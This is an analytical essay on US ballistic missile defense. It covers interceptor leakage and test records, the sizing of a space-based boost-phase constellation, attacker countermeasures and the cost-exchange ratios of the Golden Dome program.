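This is good evidence that the superpowers had trouble building decoys they could trust, but weaker evidence about North Korea. American engineers also had to beat interceptors that worked inside the atmosphere, where a decoy must be heavy to be convincing, and their commanders wanted to be nearly certain of getting through. North Korea may be content with a fair chance that one warhead arrives. In 1999 American intelligence agencies judged that countries like North Korea would probably have countermeasures by the time they flight-tested ICBMs, and that Russia and China would probably sell them the technology. In June 2024 North Korea tested a missile that it said carried three warheads and a decoy. South Korean video suggests that the test failed, which gives CSIS's view some support.

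### Four interceptors for one warhead

A defender can make up for unreliable interceptors by firing several at each target. If each has a probability *p* of destroying the warhead, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that the warhead survives all *n* of them is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

Leakage is the chance that a warhead gets past every interceptor fired at it. If each interceptor has a 55 percent chance of success, which is GMD's success rate in tests, leakage is 45 percent with one interceptor and 4 percent with four. Firing four at each of ten warheads would use 40 of GMD's 44 interceptors and still leave a 34 percent chance that at least one warhead got through.

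Now suppose there is a probability *c* that a design flaw or a convincing decoy makes every interceptor miss, and that otherwise each succeeds with probability *r*. Leakage is then

*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *r*)^*n*

The table sets *c* at 20 percent and *r* at 69 percent, so that a single interceptor still succeeds 55 percent of the time.

| Interceptors fired at one warhead | Leakage if failures are independent | Leakage with a 20% chance of a shared failure |
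|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% |
| 2 | 20% | 28% |
| 3 | 9% | 22% |
| 4 | 4% | 21% |
| 5 | 2% | 20% |

Firing more than three interceptors hardly helps. If one flaw or decoy type affects the whole attack, the average number of warheads that get through out of ten rises from 0.4 to 2.1, mainly because all ten get through one time in five.

The 20 percent is only an illustration, but shared faults are a real possibility. After the United States left the ABM Treaty, the Missile Defense Agency, which develops GMD, rushed to meet a 2004 deadline. It fielded most of its interceptors before their design had succeeded in a single intercept test. In one test, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *No Early Christmas Present*, the interceptor launched, the kill vehicle separated and all the sensors worked as planned, but the kill vehicle still missed. If a design flaw caused such a miss, firing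 four more interceptors with the same design may not help.

Good decoys also use up interceptors. If one missile releases a warhead and nine balloons that look like it, firing four interceptors at each object again takes 40. Firing one at each would take only ten but leave a 45 percent chance that the warhead survives.

The defender could save interceptors by firing one at a time and stopping after a hit. At a 55 percent success rate, a limit of four shots would use 1.7 interceptors on average. But this takes time, and the defender has to confirm that the object destroyed was the warhead. GMD has never attempted this approach in a test, and the satellite sensors that look for the flash of a collision may be unable to distinguish a hit on a warhead from a hit on a piece of the rocket.

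### Eleven hits in 20 tests

A GMD intercept test costs $200 million to $300 million, which helps explain why there have been only 20 in 25 years. The Navy, by comparison, fires a Trident II missile about five times a year. The test conditions have favored the interceptor. In every successful test, the agency chose a time when the sun would light the target brightly against a dark background. Only two tests used targets that simulated the warhead of an ICBM-range missile. When tests included decoys, they were much brighter or much dimmer than the warhead, and engineers had programmed the kill vehicle to use that difference. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a research and advocacy group, objected that this method assumes the defender knows before the attack what the warhead and decoys will look like. As of 2021, no GMD flight test had included what the Pentagon calls complex countermeasures.

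The agency has fired a salvo only once, in March 2019, when it launched two interceptors about 50 seconds apart at a single ICBM-class target. According to Defence Blog's *U.S. Missile Defense Agency complete historic missile interceptors test*, one hit the target and the other hit debris from the collision. The agency has never tested GMD against several missiles at once.

The latest of the 20 tests took place on December 11, 2023. The interceptor released its kill vehicle after firing two of its three stages, to allow a faster engagement, and hit its target. The target was an air-launched intermediate-range missile, not an ICBM, ExecutiveBiz reported. In June 2025 the Alaskan radar tracked an ICBM-like target for the first time and passed the data to GMD, but the interception was simulated. The agency had installed that radar in late 2021 without verifying that it could cue interceptors,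 according to Breaking Defense's *Missile Defense Agency's long range radar tracks ICBM test target* (2025). Novelly (2026) reported in *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* that motor problems had delayed the Next Generation Interceptor by 18 months.

The Missile Defense Agency responds to critics by saying that its tests resemble the threat it expects. In 2017 GMD hit an ICBM-class target for the first time, and the agency's director, Vice Admiral Jim Syring, called the test realistic, according to Defense Daily's *Missile Defense Head Explains Test Success, Relation To Realistic Threat*. The agency also argues that testing shows other countries that the United States can defeat their missiles, which makes those missiles less worth having. That gives the agency a good reason to want successful tests, though not necessarily difficult ones.

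The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, partly supports the agency. Its fiscal year 2025 assessment, *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, credits GMD with a demonstrated ability to defend the country against a small number of missiles with "simple countermeasures," provided all its sensors are available. That finding may not apply if North Korea's countermeasures are more complex. The office also thinks the agency often designs flight tests to demonstrate new capabilities rather than to be realistic. It adds that nobody can fully assess the wider missile defense system without a detailed simulation that the agency stopped funding in 2024.

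### Interceptions in combat

Combat is a harder test, and the early results were poor. After the 1991 Gulf War, a House committee found little evidence that the American Patriot system had hit more than a few Iraqi Scuds. In November 2017 a Saudi battery fired five Patriot interceptors at one Houthi missile, and the warhead still exploded at Riyadh's airport. If each interceptor had an independent 50 percent chance of hitting, all five would miss only about once in 32 attempts, so it is reasonable to suspect that the misses had a common cause.

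Defenses have done much better against Iran, as in the 2024 attacks on Israel. In fiscal year 2025, American destroyers and the Army's THAAD interceptors helped defend Israel. DOT&E judged that Patriot showed "some capability" against a salvo fired at Al Udeid air base in Qatar during that year's 12-day war between Iran and Israel. The office could not assess Patriot more fully because it had no access to the Army's data.

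These battles show that crews can hit ballistic missiles under fire, but they show much less about stopping ICBMs. Iran's missiles flew about 1,000 km at roughly 3 km per second, less than half the speed of an ICBM warhead. Iran also gave advance warning of its April 2024 attack. Even the Fattah-2, a hypersonic missile that Iran reportedly first used in combat in 2026, has a range of only about 1,500 km, according to Airforce Technology's *US AFGSC tests unarmed Minuteman III ICBM from Vandenberg*.

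CSIS points out that American-built defenses in Ukraine have shot down Russian missiles carrying countermeasures. But Patriot intercepts missiles inside the atmosphere, where balloons and other light decoys do not work.

The closest thing to a direct comparison is a test Congress ordered of whether the Navy's Aegis system, built to stop shorter-range missiles, could also stop an ICBM. In November 2020, a ship northeast of Hawaii destroyed an ICBM-class target under highly favorable conditions. Even so, the ship had to move to a better position, and its interceptor had to swerve harder than in any previous test.

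## Stopping missiles as they climb and the number of interceptors in orbit

A missile is a bright target during its boost phase, and a defender who hits it then doesn't have to distinguish the warhead from decoys. One hit can stop every warhead on the missile, whatever their targets, so a single boost-phase system could in principle protect a whole country.

The defender has only a few minutes to detect the launch, work out roughly where the missile is heading and get an interceptor to it. Because the launch could come at any time, the interceptor has to be nearby already.

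### Chasing a missile from behind

The American Physical Society group examined whether ships or drones could carry the interceptors, assuming a launch site in north-central North Korea. Missiles fired from there at the United States fly inland over China, so an interceptor launched from the sea has to chase them from behind. To protect every state, it must hit a liquid-fuel Hwasong-15 within about 260 seconds of the missile's launch. An interceptor flying at 5 km per second could do this from a narrow strip of sea off North Korea's eastern coast, but only if it were launched as soon as computers had worked out where to aim it. For the solid-fuel Hwasong-18, the deadline is about 145 seconds, and the group found no safe position from which the same interceptor could protect Boston. Bases in China or Russia would solve the problem, but the United States cannot rely on having them.

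Interceptors in low orbit can pass over any country but cannot stay above it. Each one circles the Earth in about 90 minutes while the Earth turns beneath it, so at any moment nearly all of them are too far from the launch site to stop a missile as it climbs.

An interceptor that arrives in time still has to hit the missile. *Boost-Phase Defense Against Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles* (Kleppner, Lamb and Mosher, 2004) summarizes an earlier American Physical Society study of this problem. The kill vehicle first steers toward the exhaust plume, but as it gets close it has to switch to the missile's body, which is much smaller and cooler. An infrared sensor could locate the body only to within about 100 meters, so the kill vehicle would also need a laser sensor. The vehicle would have to respond to changes in the missile's course in under a tenth of a second and accelerate at 15 g in the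 last few seconds. According to the 2025 study, nobody has yet demonstrated the switch from plume to body.

### How four missiles come to need 5,600 interceptors

*Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Lair, Lewis and Stein, 2026), a report for the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), estimates how many interceptors would be needed in orbit, using a method that the physicists Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller published in 1990.

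It starts with two times. Burn time is how long the missile's engines run. Release time is the delay between the missile's launch and the firing of an interceptor at it. The interceptor can fly only during the difference between them, so its reach is

*r* = *v* × (*B* − *D*)

where *v* is the interceptor's speed, *B* the burn time and *D* the release time. Each interceptor therefore covers a circle with an area of π*r*², centered on the point its satellite will have reached by the end of the burn.

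The satellites spread out over a band of the Earth that runs from the highest latitude they cross in the north to the same latitude in the south. If that latitude is *L* and the Earth's radius is *R*, the band has an area of

*A* = 4π*R*² sin *L*

Dividing *A* by π*r*² gives the number of interceptors that must orbit for each one within reach of the launch site. This is the absentee ratio, though Lair and colleagues use the term for the inverse. To have one interceptor within reach for each of *M* missiles launched together, the defender needs about

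*N* ≈ *M* × *A* / π*r*²

In one FPRI case, North Korea launches four missiles that burn for 100 seconds, and interceptors that fly at 4 km per second are released 30 seconds after launch. Each interceptor has 70 seconds to fly, so it can reach 280 km and cover about 246,000 square km. North Korea's northern edge is at 42.9° latitude, and the band from there to 42.9° south covers about 347 million square km. Dividing the band's area by the area one interceptor covers gives an absentee ratio of about 1,410, so four missiles require about 5,640 interceptors. Lair and colleagues, who also account for the small area over which the launchers are spread, get 5,646.

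The number of interceptors needed depends on the square of their reach, so small changes in timing have large effects. Cutting the release time to 15 seconds lowers the number to 3,830, while extending it to 45 seconds raises it to 9,141. Faster interceptors also reduce the number, but they need heavier rockets. At 8 km per second, 1,413 would be enough, but each satellite would weigh 5,420 kg instead of 715 kg. The whole constellation would then weigh about 7,700 tonnes, compared with about 4,000 tonnes for the larger constellation of slower interceptors.

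The formula underestimates how many interceptors the defender needs, for two reasons. First, it assumes that an interceptor reaches full speed instantly. At an acceleration of 10 g, an interceptor takes about 41 seconds to reach 4 km per second, which shortens its reach by about 80 km. Correcting for this alone would double the FPRI figure to about 11,000. Second, the formula gives only the average number of interceptors within reach. If the satellites' positions were random, fewer than four would be within reach 43 percent of the time. A well-planned constellation would have fewer gaps, but one sized for the average would still have some.

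### From 1,600 interceptors to 36,000

The American Physical Society group was stricter. Its constellations always have at least one interceptor within reach for every missile. They use 4 km per second interceptors that accelerate at 10 g, in orbits inclined at 45° to the equator. The constellations do not protect Alaska and some northern cities, because doing so would require hitting the missile 10 to 25 seconds earlier.

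The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates costs for Congress, published its own design in *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026). The design has 7,800 satellites and could engage ten ICBMs launched almost simultaneously, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026).

| Estimate | Missiles launched together | Seconds the interceptor can fly | Interceptors in orbit | Interceptors per missile |
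|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lair and colleagues | 4 burning for 100 seconds | 70 | 5,646 | 1,412 |
| American Physical Society | 4 Hwasong-15s | 220 | 1,600 | 400 |
| American Physical Society | 10 Hwasong-15s | 220 | 4,000 | 400 |
| American Physical Society, with 30 seconds to decide | 10 Hwasong-15s | 190 | 5,500 | 550 |
| American Physical Society | 10 Hwasong-18s | 120 | 16,000 | 1,600 |
| American Physical Society, with 30 seconds to decide | 10 Hwasong-18s | 90 | 36,000 | 3,600 |
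| CBO | 10 ICBMs | Not stated | 7,800 | 780 |

Most of the spread in the number of interceptors comes from differences between the missiles. A Hwasong-15 burns for nearly two minutes longer than a Hwasong-18, so a defender needs only a quarter as many interceptors to stop it.

For one Hwasong-18, the simple formula gives about 500 interceptors, or about 720 after allowing for acceleration. The American Physical Society figure is 1,600, a little more than twice as many. Much of the remaining difference comes from guaranteeing that at least one interceptor is in position. This fits the account by Kleppner and colleagues of the earlier study, in which 1,600 satellites would keep at least one interceptor, and typically two, in position against a single solid-fuel missile. The estimate for one such missile has stayed the same for two decades, although interceptors have become lighter and launches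 much cheaper, because neither change gives an interceptor more time to fly.

CBO's figure is harder to explain. Its satellites follow near-polar orbits, according to Uncrowned Armory, and so pass over practically the whole Earth. This area is about 1.4 times that of the American Physical Society's band, which by itself would raise the number of interceptors needed. But CBO's 7,800 is less than half the number the physicists estimated for ten Hwasong-18s. Lair and colleagues infer from their own model that CBO assumed a release time of about 15 seconds. By the simple formula, 780 interceptors per missile over the whole Earth need a reach of about 456 km, or 114 seconds of flight at 4 km per second. This would be enough for a missile that burns for about 130 seconds with a 15-second release time, or about 160 seconds with a 45-second one. The inference is plausible, but it depends on which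 missile and interceptor speed CBO assumed.

Tom Karako, a missile defense expert at CSIS, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that CBO had made several assumptions about the number and type of interceptors. Every estimate in the table depends on such assumptions. Earlier estimates were smaller partly because they assumed a smaller attack. Defense News (2025) reported that CBO was still relying on studies from 2004 and 2012 with constellations of 1,300 to 2,000 interceptors, and the 2012 study assumed an attack by a single ICBM.

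### Firing before anyone can decide

The release time depends first on cloud cover, because satellites cannot see a missile's plume through thick cloud. At middle latitudes such cloud rarely extends above 7 km, a height that a liquid-fuel ICBM takes about 45 seconds to reach and a solid-fuel one about 30. The plume first appears as a bright spot, and Kleppner and colleagues point out that a jet aircraft or a large fire can produce one too. Computers have to track the spot until they can tell from its speed that it is a missile and from its path roughly where it is going. That takes another 20 seconds for the liquid-fuel missile and 15 for the solid-fuel one, so the defense could fire interceptors 65 seconds after the launch of a liquid-fuel missile or 45 seconds after that of a solid-fuel one.

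Neither figure includes time for a person to decide whether to fire. Allowing 30 seconds for that decision would add 1,500 interceptors to the constellation needed against ten Hwasong-15s and 20,000 to the one needed against ten Hwasong-18s. The increase is larger for the Hwasong-18 because the interceptor had only 120 seconds to begin with. A government that wanted a smaller constellation would therefore have a strong reason to let the system fire almost automatically.

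Lair and colleagues think a 15-second release would require a breakthrough in sensors and a highly automated command system. The American Physical Society group estimates that even a solid-fuel missile would still be too low at that point for satellites to see it reliably on a cloudy day. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, has called command and control the program's "secret sauce" but has given few details. The American Physical Society group says better sensors and machine learning might save time, but nobody has worked out how much.

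An automatic system could also fire at the wrong rocket. Space launchers produce the same kind of bright plume as an ICBM, and so do sounding rockets, which carry scientific instruments briefly into space. The Norwegian rocket that alarmed Russia in 1995 was a sounding rocket. Russian officers had a few minutes to realize their mistake, while an orbital defense would have seconds. Shooting down another country's satellite launch would be a serious incident in peacetime, and in a crisis it could look like the start of a war. Countries could announce their launches in advance, but if the defender held fire for announced launches, an attacker could easily disguise a missile launch as one of them.

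Two members of the American Physical Society group have since proposed firing even earlier. In *Space-Based Missile Defense with Early Interceptor Launch Strategies*, Priedhorsky and Wells (2026) simulated interceptors that leave as soon as sensors identify a threat, before anyone knows the missile's exact path, and correct their course on the way. They found that this could substantially reduce the number needed in orbit. The National Academies had concluded in 2012 that firing before computers had a good track was counterproductive. The proposed interceptors would overcome this with motors that can vary their thrust widely, but Priedhorsky and Wells leave reliable early detection for later work. In principle, controllers could call off a mistaken interception during part of the flight by steering the interceptor away, though they would still lose it because it cannot return to its satellite.

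### Canavan and Teller against Garwin

Canavan and Teller got much more encouraging results when they used this method in 1990. Their target was the Soviet SS-18, a large liquid-fuel ICBM with up to ten warheads. Small interceptors called Brilliant Pebbles would fly at 6 km per second to stop it. They assumed the missile would release its last warhead about 600 seconds after launch. From these figures, they judged that the defense would be cost-effective at the margin, and they proposed a trial constellation of 100 interceptors.

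The 600 seconds greatly reduced the number of interceptors needed. An interceptor released after 30 seconds and traveling at 6 km per second could reach 3,420 km and cover about 7 percent of the Earth. About 14 in orbit would be enough to keep one within reach of each missile.

Richard Garwin, who had helped make the case against Sentinel two decades earlier, replied in *Nature*, which had published their article. According to Lair and colleagues, he accepted Canavan's 40 kg weight for the interceptor but not the slow-burning target. The Soviet Union already had missiles that burned out faster. Garwin estimated that its truck-mounted Topol burned for 180 seconds, and Russian data on a space launcher derived from it later gave 186. He also argued that the Soviets could build a solid-fuel missile that burned for 100 seconds and weighed only 5 percent more. Against that missile, the interceptor's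 reach would fall to 420 km, and each missile would require about 920 interceptors in orbit instead of 14.

Canavan and Teller's 600 seconds also included the time the SS-18 spent releasing its warheads. Its engines burn for 245 to 264 seconds. Then a small maneuvering stage called a bus releases the warheads one by one, each on its own course. An interceptor that hit the bus at 595 seconds could arrive after nine of the ten warheads had gone. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, treated 100 seconds after the end of the burn as the latest useful time for an interception, and considered even that too late in many cases. Meeting this deadline would take more than three times as many interceptors as Canavan and Teller estimated.

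Garwin's objection has held up well. North Korea has moved from the Hwasong-15 to the faster-burning Hwasong-18, and Russia designed the Topol's successor, the Topol-M, to burn much faster. The 100-second ICBM in the FPRI example is still hypothetical, but even shorter burn times may be possible. In the 1980s an American panel heard that a solid-fuel missile could burn out in 60 seconds if it carried up to 20 percent less payload. A 60-second burn would raise the number of interceptors in the FPRI example from about 5,600 to about 31,000. An interceptor accelerating at 10 g would not reach full speed before the missile burned out.

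### Launching many missiles at once

Since the number of interceptors needed is proportional to the number of missiles, an attacker can overwhelm the defense by launching many in quick succession. The American Physical Society group calculated that fresh interceptors would move into position in about 200 seconds, so missiles launched further apart than that would each meet a full defense.

China's Hami missile field has 110 silos within a radius of about 25 km. Lair and colleagues calculate that a defender would need 27,319 interceptors in orbit, or about 248 for each silo, if the missiles burn for 190 seconds, the defender takes 30 seconds to fire, and the interceptors have a speed of 4 km per second. That is enough for one shot at each missile, and a second shot would double the number. SpaceX's Starlink, the largest satellite constellation ever built, has about 10,500 satellites.

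Large, slow missiles are much easier targets. Lair and colleagues calculate that 2,646 interceptors would be enough against 34 Sarmats, the Russian successor to the SS-18. That is fewer than half the number needed against four small missiles that burn for 100 seconds. But the calculation allows the defender the extra 100 seconds after the engines stop, when most of the warheads may already have left the missile. If the interceptors had to arrive before the engines stopped, the defender would need about 5,500.

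An attacker can also make the defender waste interceptors. Cheap unarmed rockets with plumes like a missile's could prompt the defender to fire, especially if the system has no time to check what they are. Lair and colleagues suggest that China could gradually deplete the constellation by regularly launching research rockets designed to look like ICBMs. They also describe a two-step attack in which missiles launched from silos use up the interceptors overhead, and mobile missiles farther along the satellites' path then launch through the resulting gap. Placing satellites on several different orbital tracks could reduce this gap.

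An attacker can also fly its missiles lower. On a depressed trajectory, a missile spends less time outside the atmosphere, where interceptors from orbit work best. According to Kleppner and colleagues, a kill vehicle can safely uncover its sensors only above about 70 km, because air pressure and heating are too great below that. The lower path shortens the missile's range and exposes it to more heat and strain, which matters less for a submarine close to its target.

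Russia has tested a way to protect the warheads after the engines stop. In 2017 it flew a Topol-M with a separate small propulsion stage for each warhead instead of a shared bus. Once these stages separate, an interceptor can destroy only one warhead with each hit, so to destroy them all at once it has to reach the missile while the main engines are still burning. The extra stages add weight, so the missile can carry fewer warheads.

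Few of these methods are new. To avoid arguments about what an attacker might invent, the American Physical Society's 2003 study considered only countermeasures that countries had already used in operational weapons and that North Korea could probably copy. These countermeasures included massed launches, decoy rockets, evasive maneuvers, and releasing the warhead while the last stage was still burning.

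A defender could accept that some missiles will survive their climb and rely on midcourse defenses to stop their warheads. Sherman (2025) reported in the Inside Defense article *Griffin* that Michael Griffin, a former Pentagon technology chief, considers midcourse interception from orbit easier than hitting missiles as they climb. Each interceptor has much longer to reach its target, so it can cover a far larger area, but by then the attacker has had time to release decoys.

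### Shooting at the interceptors

An attacker could also target the satellites. Gattuso (1990), a supporter of Brilliant Pebbles, argued in *Brilliant Pebbles* that each interceptor could work largely on its own, so losing several would not weaken the system much.

That protects well against random losses, but an attacker could choose which satellites to destroy. In the FPRI example, only about four of the 5,600 interceptors are within reach of the launch site at any moment. Destroying or blinding those four as they pass overhead could open a gap for missiles launched immediately afterward. Other satellites would soon fill the gap, so the attacker would need good timing.

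The attacker would have several weapons to choose from. China and Russia have both tested missiles that destroy satellites by collision. A 1990 study at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated that small ground-launched weapons would have a cost advantage of about 40 to 1 over undefended Brilliant Pebbles, though Lair and colleagues think existing Chinese and Russian weapons cost far more than the ones in that study. Russia says at least five of its mobile ICBM divisions have a truck-mounted laser, Peresvet, to dazzle satellites, and it could also use the laser against interceptors. A nuclear explosion in orbit would damage satellites in its line of sight and fill the surrounding radiation belts with particles that harm others later. The American Physical Society group warns that a rival might attack the first interceptors to reach orbit to stop the United States from deploying the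 rest.

The interceptors could also destroy satellites, possibly including those in high orbits that warn of missile attacks. A rival would have to consider that the United States might use them this way, whatever their official purpose.

### Where an intercepted warhead lands

Hitting a missile while its engines burn stops it from accelerating but often leaves the warhead intact. The warhead then falls short of its target and may still explode. A missile gains range very quickly in its last seconds of powered flight, so where the warhead lands depends on exactly when the interceptor hits. Kleppner and colleagues calculated that an interceptor would have to hit one model of a North Korean missile within 227 seconds of launch to protect Alaska, and that the warhead might then strike Russia. In other cases the warhead could land in China, Canada or a part of the United States closer to North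 Korea.

A defender cannot easily time the intercept to avoid this, because it does not know the missile's target in advance and may not know its exact performance. The American Physical Society group points out that a warhead falling short would probably land somewhere thinly populated, during a nuclear war in which it would otherwise have destroyed its target. Even so, an American president might have to accept the risk of a nuclear explosion in Russia or China to protect an American city, and automatic firing would leave no time to consult either government.

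A partly successful interception can also make the warhead harder for the next layer of defense to stop. If the booster breaks up above the atmosphere, its fragments travel on with the surviving warhead and may confuse the sensors of the midcourse defense. The collision may also set the warhead tumbling, so that it no longer looks like the target the midcourse kill vehicle is designed to recognize.

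## What it costs to stop one more missile

A rival that feels threatened by a shield can build more missiles, and the shield's owner can respond with more interceptors. Who gives up first depends largely on how much each addition costs. If a new missile costs $20 million and the defender can offset it for $10 million, the rival gains little by building it. If offsetting it costs $10 billion, the rival can restore its deterrent whenever it likes, and the shield protects the defender only until it does.

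### Nitze's three tests

In February 1985, Paul Nitze, President Reagan's adviser on arms control, set out three tests for a missile defense. It had to work, survive an attack on itself, and be cheaper to extend than to overcome. He called the third test "cost-effective at the margin." According to a press clipping from the time (Reagan Library, 2025), this meant that overwhelming the defense would have to cost the Soviets more than maintaining it cost the United States.

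The second test concerns crisis stability. Time reported Nitze's warning that defenses unable to survive an attack would be "tempting targets," which would give the other side a reason to strike early. The third concerns arms-race stability. A week after Nitze presented his strategy in a Philadelphia speech, Deputy Secretary of State Kenneth Dam wrote in a private note, which appears in the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech, that the central problem was reconciling Reagan's missile defense program with deep cuts in nuclear weapons. The Soviets were arguing that the program would force them to build more ICBMs, but building more would be a losing strategy for them if the defense passed Nitze's third test.

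### $10 billion against $20 million

The usual measure for the third test is the cost-exchange ratio. *Cost of space-based laser ballistic missile defense* defines it as the defender's cost of destroying a missile divided by the attacker's cost of deploying another one. Above 1, the attacker can expand more cheaply than the defender. For interceptors in orbit, the ratio is

*nc* / *m*

where *n* is the number of interceptors that must orbit for each missile launched, *c* the cost of building and launching one interceptor, and *m* the price of the missile.

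The American Physical Society group assumed a 400 kg interceptor in a 200 kg housing that supplies power and communications. It used the National Academies' 2012 prices of $19 million to $32 million per tonne for the hardware and $13 million to $22 million per tonne for the launch. At those prices, each interceptor costs $19 million to $32 million in orbit. Stopping ten Hwasong-15s, with 30 seconds to decide whether to fire, takes 5,500 interceptors and costs $100 billion to $180 billion, or $10 billion to $18 billion per missile. The group estimated that an additional ICBM costs about $20 million, so stopping one costs 500 to 900 times as much as adding one. The group gave a rounder figure of 1,000.

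The $20 million figure comes from the cost of America's Minuteman III, and North Korea may pay more or less. *Post-Cold War Conflict Deterrence* (1997) put the cost of a nuclear weapon and its delivery system at $10 million to $100 million. Even at $100 million, the ratio of the attacker's cost to the defender's would be 100 to 180.

The ratio also applies only to missiles launched together from the same area, because a missile fired several minutes later or from another continent would meet interceptors the defender had already bought.

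Ground-based interceptors also fail Nitze's third test, but by much less than those in orbit. The Arms Control Association's *New ICBM Interceptor to Cost $18 Billion* reports a Pentagon estimate of $2.3 billion for 21 operational Next Generation Interceptors, or about $110 million each, excluding development costs. Against a $20 million missile with one warhead, the defender spends 5.5 times as much as the attacker if it fires one interceptor and 22 times as much if it fires four. If the missile also releases nine convincing balloons, firing one interceptor at each object raises the ratio to 55.

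### If launches and satellites become ten times cheaper

Launch prices have already fallen. The American Physical Society group cites about $1,400 per kg on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy rocket, 9 to 16 times lower than the 2012 figure, and estimates that SpaceX's Starlink satellites cost about $3 million per tonne, including launch. The table applies such savings to the group's interceptors, allowing 30 seconds for the decision to fire and assuming that either missile costs $20 million.

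| Costs | Ratio against Hwasong-15s | Ratio against Hwasong-18s |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 prices | 530–890 | 3,500–5,800 |
| Launch ten times cheaper | 330–560 | 2,200–3,700 |
| Hardware ten times cheaper | 250–420 | 1,600–2,700 |
| Both ten times cheaper | 53–89 | 350–580 |
| Starlink's cost per tonne | 50 | 320 |

A tenfold fall in both costs would be a remarkable achievement, but the attacker could undo most of it by switching to the faster-burning Hwasong-18. The ratio would fall to 1 against the Hwasong-15 only if each interceptor cost about $36,000, including its launch. Elon Musk has said that SpaceX's Starship will carry cargo to orbit for $20 per kg. At that price, launching each interceptor would cost $12,000, leaving $24,000 to build the interceptor and its housing.

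Cheaper launches have a limited effect on the total cost because launches made up less than half of it even at the old prices. In May 2025 CBO updated two older studies, replacing launch prices of about $10,000 per pound with the current $1,200. This change alone cut the estimated 20-year cost by 30 to 40 percent, Breaking Defense (2025) reported. The older studies had put the total at $264 billion to $831 billion, including $116 billion to $335 billion for launches, according to Defense News.

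Nobody knows what a mass-produced interceptor would cost. Lair and colleagues found figures from $1.3 million, based on the Brilliant Pebbles program, to more than $110 million for a single experimental satellite. Booz Allen Hamilton, a defense contractor, has proposed 2,000 small interceptors for about $25 billion, or roughly $12 million each after launch costs. The physicist David Wright considers these interceptors far too light for the job. For comparison, a GMD kill vehicle cost about $60 million in today's money, and the Navy's SM-3 Block IIA interceptor costs nearly $30 million, including its rocket.

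Lair and colleagues chose the figure of $1.3 million per interceptor to be generous to the defender, and combined it with SpaceX's commercial launch price of about $4,200 per kg. On those assumptions, their 5,646 interceptors against four fast-burning missiles would cost about $24 billion, and the ratio would still be about 300. Launches would account for 70 percent of the cost, so cheaper rockets would help a great deal, but only if the interceptors really cost as little as $1.3 million each.

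They also give a much lower price for a constellation against Russia's Sarmat missiles, with two interceptors for each missile: $4 billion up front and $115 million a year. These figures look like a mistake. The constellation would need about 5,300 interceptors, which at $1.3 million each would cost $6.9 billion excluding launch and about $23 billion including it. Replacing a fifth of them each year, as they assume elsewhere, would cost $4.6 billion a year.

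### Thirty thousand satellites in 20 years

In May 2026 CBO estimated that building a national missile defense with the capabilities Trump had ordered and running it for 20 years would cost about $1.2 trillion in 2026 dollars. Interceptors in orbit account for $743 billion of this, according to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. That is about 60 percent of the total and 70 percent of the acquisition costs.

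CBO expects each satellite to cost $22 million on average, even though it assumes a launch price of only $500 per kg, which is lower than typical prices today. The first 7,800 satellites would cost about $172 billion, within the American Physical Society's range for a defense against the same number of missiles. At these prices, launches make up less than 5 percent of the cost of the space layer, so even free launches would save little.

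Most of the $743 billion goes toward replacing satellites. To reach a missile during its boost phase, they have to orbit at about 300 to 500 km, where the thin upper atmosphere slows them until they fall and burn up. Each lasts about five years. The United States would have to launch nearly 1,600 replacements every year, at an annual cost of about $35 billion. Keeping 7,800 satellites in orbit for 20 years would take roughly 30,000 in total. An interceptor on the ground can last 20 years or more, and crews can repair and upgrade it. Refueling the satellites might extend their lives, but Lair and colleagues point out that this would require thousands of risky approaches by other spacecraft and a refueling port on every interceptor, and that the satellites would still need replacing when other parts failed.

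The rest of CBO's design would greatly expand ground-based defenses. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* lists three midcourse sites with 60 interceptors each, four sites with 48 SM-3s each, and 35 regional sites with shorter-range interceptors that could also engage cruise missiles. Satellites for warning and tracking would add about $90 billion.

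CBO concluded that the whole system could fully engage an attack by North Korea or a small attack by Russia or China. A full-scale Russian or Chinese attack would overwhelm it. Without the interceptors in orbit, the 20-year cost would fall to $448 billion, according to Defense One's *Golden Dome plan would cost $1.2 trillion, CBO finds*, but the system would no longer meet Trump's order, which specifically called for space-based interceptors.

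### The Pentagon's $185 billion

The Pentagon estimates that Golden Dome will cost about $185 billion over ten years. CBO's estimate is higher partly because it covers a longer period, but it is also higher per year, at about $60 billion compared with the Pentagon's $18.5 billion. CBO suggested that the Pentagon may also be planning a smaller system, or may expect to fund some of it from other budgets, such as the accounts the armed services use to buy their missiles.

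CBO's design without interceptors in orbit would cost about $22 billion a year, close to what the Pentagon plans to spend. Replacing the satellites in CBO's full design would alone cost almost twice that planned spending each year. So the $185 billion could pay for better defenses on the ground and perhaps a small number of interceptors in orbit, but it seems unlikely to pay for thousands. General Guetlein has told Congress that the Pentagon will not produce space-based boost-phase interceptors unless it can do so affordably.

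Todd Harrison, a budget analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, concludes more bluntly that the administration is not building what the order described. His estimates range from $250 billion to $2.4 trillion, depending mainly on the number of interceptors in orbit. Guetlein replies that outside analysts are "not estimating what I'm building" and that they simply multiply the costs of older systems. He may be right about some of the hardware, and outsiders cannot check because most of the design is secret. But a new way of buying satellites does not change orbits or burn times, which mainly determine how many interceptors are needed.

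### The price of destroying an interceptor

An attacker can respond to a defense by buying more missiles, decoys, faster-burning missiles or weapons that destroy satellites, and it will presumably choose whichever costs least. A defense that passes Nitze's third test against additional missiles might still fail it against one of the other options.

The 40-to-1 advantage of anti-satellite weapons over undefended Brilliant Pebbles comes from Roger Speed's Livermore study, *ASATs vs Brilliant Pebbles* (1990), and applies to a general war. Speed put the advantage at only 4 to 1 in a war of attrition, where the attacker has to wear down the whole constellation. In a general war, it may need only a brief gap in the constellation over its launch sites. Speed also considered adding maneuvering, decoys, and defensive rockets to protect the satellites, but none of these was clearly worth its cost.

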